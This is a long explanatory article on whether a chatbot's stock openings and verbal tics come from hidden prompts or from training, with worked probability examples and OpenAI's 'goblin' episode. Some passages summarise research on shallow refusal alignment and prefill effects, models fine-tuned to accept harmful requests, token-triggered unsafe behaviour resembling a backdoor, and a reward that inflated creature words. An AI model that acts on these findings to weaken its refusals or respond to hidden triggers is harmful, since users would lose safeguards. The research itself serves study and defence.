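Published prompts help researchers tell whether a phrase was requested or learned, although the absence of a line asking for the phrase may not prove that it is a habit. For example, three Claude prompts gained a new passage on a known date in November 2025, so researchers can check whether the models apologized less from that day. If apologies declined in all three models at once, the new passage would be a better explanation than three separate changes in training.

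But the absence of a line from a published prompt proves little, as the missing Grok sentence and tool descriptions show. The published prompt may also be for a different product. Anthropic's prompts apply to its apps but not to its API, through which other companies' programs use Claude, so a developer who sees an odd opening in API output can't explain it with the app's prompt. Willison found signs that GPT-5 may receive a hidden system prompt from OpenAI even through the API, where developers might assume theirs is the only one.

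Even a complete prompt shows only what someone asked the model to do. Shortly after its release in July 2025, Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the system prompt did not tell it to do this. xAI's explanation, which Willison quoted, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". Someone who saw only the later prompt would find Musk's influence mentioned as something to avoid, and would have to guess that the behaviour came before the instruction.

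The reverse mistake is to blame the model for the effects of a forgotten instruction. *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* (Gwern, 2025) describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models could not do the simplest copyediting. The cause turned out to be an old system prompt that the user had written for ChatGPT.

When a prompt does contain a matching line, how much the line contributed depends on what the model would have written without it. In the example at the start, "Certainly" opened 5% of replies without the instruction and 97% with it. Assuming the instruction never prevents the word, about 5 of every 97 replies that open with "Certainly" would have done so anyway. If the model already used the word 90% of the time, the figure would be 90 out of 97. The prompt and the replies would look the same in both cases. Measuring the difference requires running the model without the line, which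 the operator can do and a user usually can't.

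## Openings that models learn in training

If a model opens 90% of its replies with "Certainly" with no added instructions, it learned to do so in training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, and then trains it on people's preferences. Either stage can make one opening much more likely, and together they can make it almost certain.

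### Habits from example replies

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a conversation x with a finished reply y, and the training software adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)), with the sum over all positions t in the reply.

The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. Over many examples, the loss on the first word is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data. If 60% of the example replies to a kind of request open with "Certainly", an ideally trained model will open 60% of its own replies that way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a real model's output can be more or less varied than this target, depending on the model and the dataset. Supervised training is therefore most likely to produce a near-certain opening when nearly all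 the examples start alike.

Developers often train a model on another model's replies, and the new model picks up the other's habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 base model on replies from Llama 3.1 and another on replies from Gemma 2. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. So a model may open its replies like ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's output, even if the two products share no prompt.

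### How a slight preference becomes a near-fixed opening

In the second stage, people or a model standing in for them compare pairs of replies, and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Suppose two replies are identical except that one opens with "Certainly" and the other with "Here", and that raters choose "Certainly" 55% of the time. Before this stage, the model opens with "Certainly" in 20% of cases and with "Here" in 80%. A formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the result of one complete round of training:

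p_new(C) = p_ref(C) · q(C) / [p_ref(C) · q(C) + p_ref(H) · q(H)].

C stands for "Certainly" and H for "Here". The term p_ref is an opening's probability under the reference model, which is the model before the round, and q is the share of raters who prefer that opening. Multiplying p_ref by q gives 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11 for "Certainly" and 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 for "Here", so the new probability of "Certainly" is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.36), or about 23%.

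That is a small change, but it compounds if the developer repeats the process, using the latest model as the reference each time. Each round multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22.

| Rounds | Odds of "Certainly" to "Here" | Probability of "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 20 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 103 | 99% |

The raters' preferences haven't changed. They would still choose "Here" in 45% of comparisons, even though the model now almost never writes it.

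A single round can have the same effect if the developer lets the model move further from the reference. Preference training normally includes a penalty on this movement, weighted by β, and the odds change by a factor of (55/45)^(1/β). The formula above corresponds to β = 1. At β = 0.05, one round multiplies the odds as much as twenty rounds do in the table. Without any penalty, according to a theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reward is highest when the model gives the best-scoring reply a probability of 1. A 51% majority for an opening would then be enough to make the model always use it.

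By the same arithmetic, an established habit is hard to remove. If "Certainly" already opens 99% of replies and raters prefer "Here" by 55 to 45, one round of preference training at β = 1 reduces that share only to 98.8%. An opening learned from the example replies can therefore survive preference training even when raters mildly dislike it.

The example isolates a single word, but real rewards usually apply to a whole reply, so a word can become more likely because it tends to appear in replies that people like for other reasons. Some evidence suggests that raters do favour the words that models overuse. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models use considerably more after learning from human feedback. In its experiment, people preferred texts with many of these words to texts with few, though it is unclear whether this reflects who the raters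 were or the task they were given. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites earlier work finding that raters also tend to favour replies to which a base model gives a high probability, even when the replies are equally correct. That would give conventional phrases an advantage, though rewards may also encourage odder habits, such as the talk of goblins that OpenAI had to ban in Codex.

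### How much post-training narrows the choice

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with what they call the branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token. It equals exp(H), where H is the entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), averaged over the positions in a text. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Twelve equally likely tokens give a factor of 12, and two tokens at 95% and 5% give about 1.2.

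Yang and colleagues report these figures for the beginning of a reply in the cases with the largest drop, 12 for the base model and 1.2 after post-training. Over the whole reply, post-training reduced the branching factor by two to five times. In a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning reduced it more than preference training did in the smaller of two OLMo 2 models (42.3% against 20.5%), but less in the larger one (14.9% against 25.6%). In a different series of models, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured a 34% fall in entropy per token from preference training.

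Repeated rounds don't always narrow the choice as steadily as in the "Certainly" example, where the raters' preference was the same in every round. Yang and colleagues found that an iterative method, which keeps collecting judgements on the model's latest replies, preserved some of the variety that a single round of preference training removed. They suggest that the fresh judgements expose the model to replies that a fixed set of comparisons would have missed.

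Sampling settings also matter less when the distribution is narrow. If "Certainly" has a probability of 99% and "Here" 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves "Certainly" at about 91%. An opening that persists at a higher temperature may therefore still come from the weights. *PRISM* (2026) attributes lost variety partly to post-training data and learned weights, not only to how software samples tokens. The narrowing depends on context, since *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found low entropy mainly in the assistant's turn and on the model's own text.

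### Which words change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to locate the effects of post-training. Its method, token-distribution shift, compares a post-trained model with its base model, one token at a time.

1. The post-trained model answers a question, always choosing its most likely token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and all the tokens before that position, including those that the post-trained model wrote.
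3. The researchers rank the base model's possible next tokens by probability and look up the token that the post-trained model chose.
4. A position is unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

The table applies this to part of a reply about the smallest breed of dog. The ranks are invented for illustration.

| Token chosen | Text of the reply before it | Rank under the base model | Class |
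|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | None | 25 | Shifted |
| you | Thank | 1 | Unshifted |
| for | Thank you | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | Thank you for | 2 | Marginal |
| Chihuahua | Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the | 1 | Unshifted |

Training shifts only the choice of "Thank", because the base model would continue in much the same way after that word. A whole stock sentence can therefore depend on one changed word choice.

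When Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share is slightly higher than the 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues give for three pairs of models, including this one. Informative words, such as the name of the dog breed, were mostly unshifted. The shifted positions contained many words of style and caution, such as "Hello", "Thank", "Great", "However" and "sorry". The differences were greatest early in a reply and faded later.

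The method can miss a learned opening because it records only ranks. If the base model gives "Here" a probability of 30%, ahead of every other word, and post-training raises it to 99%, the position still counts as unshifted. The share of shifted positions therefore understates how much more predictable post-training makes a model.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, repeated the analysis on larger models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families and on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They found that base models were uncertain where post-training had changed the choice of token, which often included the start of a reply. On a set of maths problems, when the Llama 2 base model's most likely token had a probability below 10%, the chat model chose a different token over 90% of the time. This fits the worked example, since a modest preference can more easily change which word is most likely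 when no word has a large lead.

Fei and colleagues also had a small post-trained model supply a word whenever a large base model was uncertain. In one example, it began the answer with "Sure, I'd", and the base model continued in the same helpful tone. Yang and colleagues used this technique to test whether a few such words could explain the narrowing, and found that they lowered the base model's branching factor. Most of the supplied words came near the beginning of the output. The researchers infer that post-training mainly directs a model towards predictable continuations it already had.

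Added text can produce the same style without post-training. Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three example conversations in which each answer began by affirming the question. In the researchers' own evaluation, the strongest base models then matched or surpassed their post-trained versions. A courteous, well-organised reply could therefore come from either added text or post-training.

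### Refusals and the first few tokens

Models can learn to begin refusals with the same few words almost every time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two downloadable models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers could run both models without an outside provider that might have inserted these openings. Someone who saw the same rates in a commercial chatbot could easily take the openings for canned messages.

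Qi and colleagues then compared each model with its base version using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)], where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. On harmful requests, it was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the reply.

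The opening also strongly affected what followed. Without a prefill, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers prefilled "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to those of the post-trained models, which were 0% and 2.1% with no prefill. Shorter phrases were less effective but still brought the rates below 17%. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from pretraining text how a sentence that starts with a refusal usually continues. Conversely, a reply that does not start with the usual refusal is less reliably safe.

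Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why the changes concentrate at the start in a follow-up, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that the training signal weakens over the course of a reply, partly because every later token depends on the early ones. For a Llama 3.1 model, they measured divergence from the base model at about 1.8 for early positions and about 0.5 for late ones. Their account predicts this difference, but it would also be expected if later tokens needed less change once the opening had set the direction.

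The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies began their visible answer immediately, whereas many current models reason first. The percentages for Llama 2 and the early Gemma model therefore show what training did to those models, but are a poor guide to how often a current model will refuse in the same words.

### Wording that identifies a model

If training gives each model its own habits, a model should be recognisable from its text. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to five services, which ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

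They then altered the texts to find out what the classifier relied on. When they removed punctuation and formatting and put the words in random order, a newly trained classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. When they shuffled the letters instead, accuracy fell to 39.1%. Most of the identifying information was therefore in the choice of words, with much less in their order.

The first token alone was enough to identify which model wrote a reply with about 50% accuracy. The models differed clearly in how often they used particular first words. ChatGPT tended to begin with "Certainly", while Claude more often referred back to the user's material with phrases such as "Based on the text". These are differences in frequency, so a single reply that opens with "Certainly" is weak evidence about which model wrote it.

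Instructions about length and format did not remove the habits. In a second group of four downloadable models, a classifier identified which model had written a reply with 96.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked the models for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Sampling settings were much harder to detect. A classifier trained to tell which of two sampling methods had produced a Llama reply was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

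Classifiers can, to some extent, tell models apart even when the models have the same training data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of identical design on the same 100 billion tokens and changed only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the data. Their two classifiers identified the right model 44.5% and 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When they fine-tuned copies of one model on the same examples in different orders, the order also left a detectable trace.

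This signature is faint. The classifiers learned from a million texts per model, and in longer runs the models became harder to tell apart as training went on. A random seed is therefore unlikely to explain an opening that users notice in every reply. The experiment still shows that a developer can give a model a distinctive pattern of wording without choosing it.

More recent models differ in ways a reader could notice. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six current models the same prompts and system prompt. In texts on health misinformation, GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,236 contractions such as "don't" per million words (roughly one in every 800 words), and Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,612 (roughly one in every 33). Claude Haiku 4.5 also opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

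These habits can change greatly between versions. The older Claude Haiku in the same comparison used about 2,550 contractions per million words, a twelfth of the newer model's rate. If a chatbot suddenly opens its replies differently, its provider may have replaced the model without changing the prompt.

Training alone can therefore produce an opening that is both rigid and specific to one model. Results from the commercial services in these studies aren't enough to establish this by themselves, because the providers may add prompts that the researchers never saw. The 97.1% accuracy that Sun and colleagues report could be partly due to such prompts, and Rudnicka and Juzek controlled only the system prompt that they sent.

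Downloadable models are better evidence because researchers can run them without a provider. The four downloadable models in Sun and colleagues' second group were almost as easy to identify as the commercial ones, and their base versions, which had no post-training, could still be identified with 87.3% accuracy. Rudnicka and Juzek ran three of their current models themselves, and two of these differed more than threefold in how often they used contractions. Mistral Nemo used about 7,505 per million words and Qwen3 about 2,260. Outsiders can't run Claude Haiku 4.5 this way because its weights are not public, so they can't rule out that a hidden instruction contributed to its disclaimers.

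## When inserted text and learned habits act together

Claude Haiku 4.5's disclaimers might also have a mixed cause, such as an instruction that works only because of how Anthropic trained the model. To tell this from inserted text or a learned habit acting alone, someone has to change the text and the weights separately and see which change makes the behaviour disappear.

### The two-by-two removal test

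The test compares four conditions. The added text is present or absent, and the model has either its current weights or the weights from before the training in question. Each letter in the table stands for how often the behaviour occurs.

| | Added text present | Added text absent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | a | b |
| Original weights | c | d |

If the behaviour is common with both the text and the new weights (a) and rare with neither (d), the other two rates identify the cause.

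| Cause | Text deleted, changed weights kept (b) | Original weights restored, text kept (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Rare | Common |
| Training | Common | Rare |
| Combination of the two | Rare | Rare |
| Either one is enough | Common | Common |

"Original" has to mean a particular earlier version of the model. In a broad sense, the effect of every instruction depends on training, since a model with random weights couldn't follow one. If the question is whether last month's fine-tuning caused an opening, the original weights are the ones from just before that fine-tuning.

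Real rates often fall between rare and common. In that case, a − b − c + d measures the combined effect of the text and the training beyond their separate effects. If an opening has a rate of 1% with neither, 3% with the text alone, 5% with the training alone and 60% with both, the result is 60 − 5 − 3 + 1 = 53, so 53 of the 60 percentage points require both.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested all four conditions on Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model. Without a system prompt, the original model accepted none of the harmful requests. With a prompt that told it to accept them, it accepted 76.1%. After fine-tuning on examples of acceptance, it accepted 100% with or without that prompt. The prompt or the fine-tuning alone was enough for most requests, so someone who deleted the prompt from the fine-tuned model would see no change and might wrongly conclude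 that the prompt had no effect on the original model either.

### Habits tied to a persona prompt

A model may show a habit only when the system prompt sets a particular persona, even though the persona text doesn't ask for it. Zhao and colleagues produced such habits in an experiment motivated by OpenAI's trouble with goblins, described below. They instructed a language model to always include the word "Goblin" in its answers to varied questions. They then fine-tuned models on those answers, using a different system prompt for each model, and tested every model under all the prompts.

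How far the habit spread depended on the prompt used in training. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in an average of 39.4% under other prompts, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When the researchers trained a model under a persona called Playful Mentor, the gap was 61.9 points. Most of that habit appeared only with both the training and the persona, assuming an untrained model with the same persona would seldom mention goblins.

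Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how closely a prompt resembles the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when it has no instructions. They measured this by comparing the model's internal state under each prompt with its state with no system message. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours and 15 training prompts, habits spread less when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama 3.1 model, but it varied between behaviours. The researchers do not claim that distance predicts exactly how far a given habit will spread.

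They also reversed the effect of training at particular tokens by replacing the trained model's activations (the internal values it computes for each token) with those of the untrained model. Doing this at the system prompt's tokens greatly reduced goblin mentions in models whose habit was tied to one prompt. In the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the replacement worked instead at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Those tokens are part of every conversation, which would explain why that model's habit also appeared under other prompts.

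Persona text can trigger a learned habit without containing an instruction to produce it, so a habit that stops when a user switches off the persona may still come from training. Users could check by running the same text on the original weights, but users of commercial chatbots rarely have access to them.

### Prompts trained into the weights

A developer can also train a model to behave as if a prompt were present and then delete the prompt, a method called context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it because a long prompt uses up some of the model's limited input space and wastes computing power and memory. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the 2021 prompt consisted of fourteen conversations with an assistant that always behaved as the developers wanted.

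The developer gives the model a question together with the prompt and uses the resulting probabilities as a target. A copy of the model then receives the question without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) states the loss as

L = the average over questions x of KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_new(y | x) ),

where t is the prompt, y is the reply and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take the instruction to begin every reply with "Certainly", which raised that opening from 5% to 97%. If all other openings count as one alternative, the divergence at the first word starts at about 2.77. It reaches zero when the new model opens with "Certainly" 97% of the time without the instruction.

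Training a model on the text of a prompt would have a different effect from putting that text in its context. In an example from the 2021 work, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't at first. It does pick up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. Similarly, fine-tuning on the sentence "Begin every reply with 'Certainly'" would make a model more likely to write that sentence, but not necessarily to begin its replies with "Certainly".

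If the developer deletes the prompt after distillation, the test shows training as the cause of "Certainly", because there is no added text to remove and restoring the old weights would bring the rate back to 5%. If the developer leaves the prompt in place, either the prompt or the new weights would be enough to produce the word. The test therefore identifies what keeps a behaviour going now, which may differ from what started it. After the deletion, someone who obtained the current prompt would find no request for "Certainly" and could easily miss that a developer had once written one.

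The training can leave part of the prompt in place. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the trained copy can keep a short prompt with far fewer explanations and examples than the original. Its behaviour then depends on both the remaining text and the new weights.

### Special tokens with a learned meaning

A special token is a very short piece of added text that has no effect of its own until training gives it one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a method in which developers add a new token to the vocabulary, use it in prompts, and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains the embedding on pairs of replies, where the preferred reply has the desired quality and the rejected one resembles the model's usual output.

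Because the rest of the model stays frozen, its output without the token is exactly the same as before training, so b equals d. With an untrained embedding, the token has no learned meaning. The behaviour is designed to need both the inserted token and its trained embedding, so deleting the token or resetting its embedding removes the behaviour. Reasoning tags in chat templates also depend on training, but developers teach those by training the whole model.

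An English instruction differs from a trained token because the original model can already understand it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the two on models before fine-tuning, using pairs of answers in which one was reckless. An English label for the reckless behaviour increased the log-probability of the reckless answer, relative to the other one, by 4 to 14, which multiplies the odds by between about 55 and 1.2 million. A trained token increased it by only 0.6 to 1.6 on Qwen, which multiplies the odds by about 2 to 5, and had no effect on Gemma. The token's effect in the finished system depended more on the fine-tuned model than on the token's embedding.

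On a third model, OLMo, any one-word system prompt had a similar effect, even "thing". Deleting a token would be misleading there, because the change could come from having no system prompt at all. Replacing the token with a neutral word is a fairer comparison.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use a special token to contain bad behaviour. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that behaved unsafely when a "quarantine" token was present and normally when it was absent. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. Without the documents, the same system prompts did not reduce the rate,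 so their wording alone was not enough.

The containment was incomplete, and the results did not hold reliably in a smaller and a larger model. Prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. A test that removes only the token can therefore leave other text that triggers the same habit.

### Instructions that suppress a habit

Added text can also explain why a behaviour is missing. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then cut acceptance to 26.2% with a system prompt that told it to refuse them. The original model accepted none with or without that prompt, so the instruction explains only the fine-tuned model's refusals.

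A user who saw the fine-tuned model only with its safety prompt might credit its training for its usual refusals. Deleting the prompt would reveal the opposite habit. The 26.2% is a clue to that habit, since it shows that the prompt didn't fully suppress it.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

In April 2026 OpenAI published the code of Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding tool. The code included the base instructions for GPT-5.5. On April 28 Willison (2026) quoted a line from them that forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's finding that the line appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. The instructions for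 earlier models in the same file do not contain the line, which Ars Technica took as a sign of a new problem.

One early explanation, reflected in PC Gamer's headline *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, was a hard-coded bias against goblins. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* considered whether the creatures were canary words, planted to detect tampering with the prompt, but suggested that more random words would work better. Others suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied it. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), reasoned that companies keep system prompts short, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the line about them.

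Other evidence already supported Mollick. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his logs from agents that ran on GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, which is separate from Codex, and found that one agent had used "goblin" several times in a single day. Pash replied that this was one of the reasons for the fixed instruction OpenAI had written into Codex to stop the model from mentioning goblins.

OpenAI's own explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), traces the habit back to at least November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the suggestion of a safety researcher who had noticed them. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. The problem was therefore older than it had seemed from earlier Codex instructions, which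 lacked the line.

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports a complaint that "goblin" was turning up in almost every conversation. This time OpenAI found that most mentions came from one of the personalities that ChatGPT let users choose. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which means its replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts that OpenAI quotes don't mention any creatures.

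OpenAI then looked for the cause in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs. It used Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was or how often an individual output with either word scored higher.

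The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

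The press accounts repeat these figures correctly but disagree about other details. Gizmodo dates OpenAI's post to a Monday and PC Gamer to a Thursday, but April 29 was a Wednesday. PC Gamer also describes the goblins as a quirk of Codex's personality, but the reward came from a ChatGPT setting.

### OpenAI's comparisons as a removal test

OpenAI tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, to find out whether the habit was spreading. This amounts to a two-by-two test in which the persona prompt is the added text.

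| | With the Nerdy prompt | Without the Nerdy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Later in training | Mentions have risen | Mentions have risen by nearly the same proportion |
| Earlier in training | Starting level | Starting level |

Training can raise two rates by the same proportion but by very different absolute amounts. Suppose that before training, goblins appeared in 2% of Nerdy replies and about 0.026% of other replies, a rate 78 times lower. If training multiplies both rates by five, they reach 10% and 0.13%. The quantity a − b − c + d is then about 7.9 percentage points, so most goblins in Nerdy replies depend on both the prompt and the training. Other replies have no Nerdy prompt, so their increase comes from training alone.

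OpenAI's other comparisons support the same conclusion. After it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. If the users who had chosen Nerdy switched to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, about a third of the mentions would remain. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt, so removing the prompt had not eliminated the habit.

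These production figures are weaker evidence than a controlled test. For example, people who choose a Nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, which would increase the share of goblin mentions under that prompt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also differ in much more than their exposure to one reward.

### Running Codex without the instruction

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but training of GPT-5.5 had begun before the company found the cause, so it added the instruction to Codex as a temporary measure. PC Gamer mentions a post by one user who said the goblin references continued after the update, so the suppression may have been only partial.

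OpenAI also published a command that lets users undo the suppression. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, drops every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. A user can give Codex the same tasks with and without those lines and count how often the replies mention creatures. Since the weights are the same in both cases, a consistent difference would come from those lines. The comparison needs many replies, because a word that appears in 1% of replies will be absent from a set of 100 about 37% of the time.

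The command removes only lines that contain "goblins", so Codex still runs with other added text. For example, it keeps the line just before the ban, which Gizmodo quotes and which tells the model to match the tone of its final answer to its personality. If creatures appear after the ban is gone, the remaining instructions could be encouraging them. Users could delete those too, but they can't switch to GPT-5.5's earlier weights, so they can run only half of the two-by-two test.

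### What outsiders cannot check

The reward, the training data and the ChatGPT traffic are all private, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's percentages. The text of its post gives shares and relative increases but not the underlying rates, and a rise of 175% from a very low starting point could still leave goblins rare. It also omits the number of datasets the audit covered and parts of the Nerdy prompt.

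The biggest gap in the evidence is about what caused the spread. Mentions of goblins rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, as OpenAI's explanation predicts. But the same pattern would appear if something else in training had made creature words more common everywhere. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI reports no such run, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

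The experiments by Zhao and colleagues make OpenAI's account plausible but don't confirm it. Their Playful Mentor result seems to count against it, since a model that learned to mention goblins under that persona did so mostly under that persona. But when they first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under a persona, the average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled outputs could have had a similar effect if the fine-tuning examples no longer included the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI does not say in its post whether they included it. The researchers also taught the habit to small models through example answers, whereas OpenAI's began with a reward in a much larger system.

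## What repeated wording reveals about its cause

Most people who notice a repeated opening can't delete the hidden prompt or restore a model's earlier weights. They have only the replies, and they often reason from them like this:

1. The opening never varies.
2. A model that draws its words at random would vary its opening.
3. Therefore someone has hard-coded the opening.

The first premise covers only the replies collected so far, such as those the Cursor user received, which kept beginning with "You're absolutely right!" The second premise is false when the model has learned the opening strongly enough.

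### Why sampling need not vary an opening

Sampling produces variety only if more than one token has a substantial probability. Yang and colleagues found as few as 1.2 effective choices at the start of a reply. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature did not cause the narrowness. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which post-trained models kept giving the same answer even when researchers asked for a random draw. The problem grew with every stage of post-training, although the models could describe the right distribution.

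Reasoning models have some of the most regular openings. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning of DeepSeek and Qwen3 models commonly starts with "Okay" or "Alright". Developers then fine-tune new models on this reasoning, and the new models learn the same openings. DASD-4B-Thinking, which was trained on different examples, starts with "We need" instead. Someone who used only one of these models could easily mistake its first words for part of the template.

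Different companies' models can also produce the same words. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two rival companies are unlikely to have both inserted that phrase. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that much of the sameness comes from giving every model the same prompt, though some remained after accounting for this. Counts of openings have the same problem, because 100 replies to one question only show how the model opens its answer to that question.

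At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so even a long passage can repeat exactly. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen3 model responded to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different replies instead of one. The load on a server affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. Yet all 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 continuing with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The model generated the shared opening as well as the rest, though a reader could mistake that opening for a stored passage.

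### How much a run of identical replies proves

If the model produces an opening with probability p, independently in each reply, the chance that n replies in a row all have it is pⁿ.

| Rate of the opening | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

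A run of 100 identical replies is good evidence that the rate is at least about 97%, since a lower rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Raising that minimum to 99.9% would take a run of about 3,000. A forced opening has a rate of 100%, and no run is long enough to distinguish that from a rate very slightly below it.

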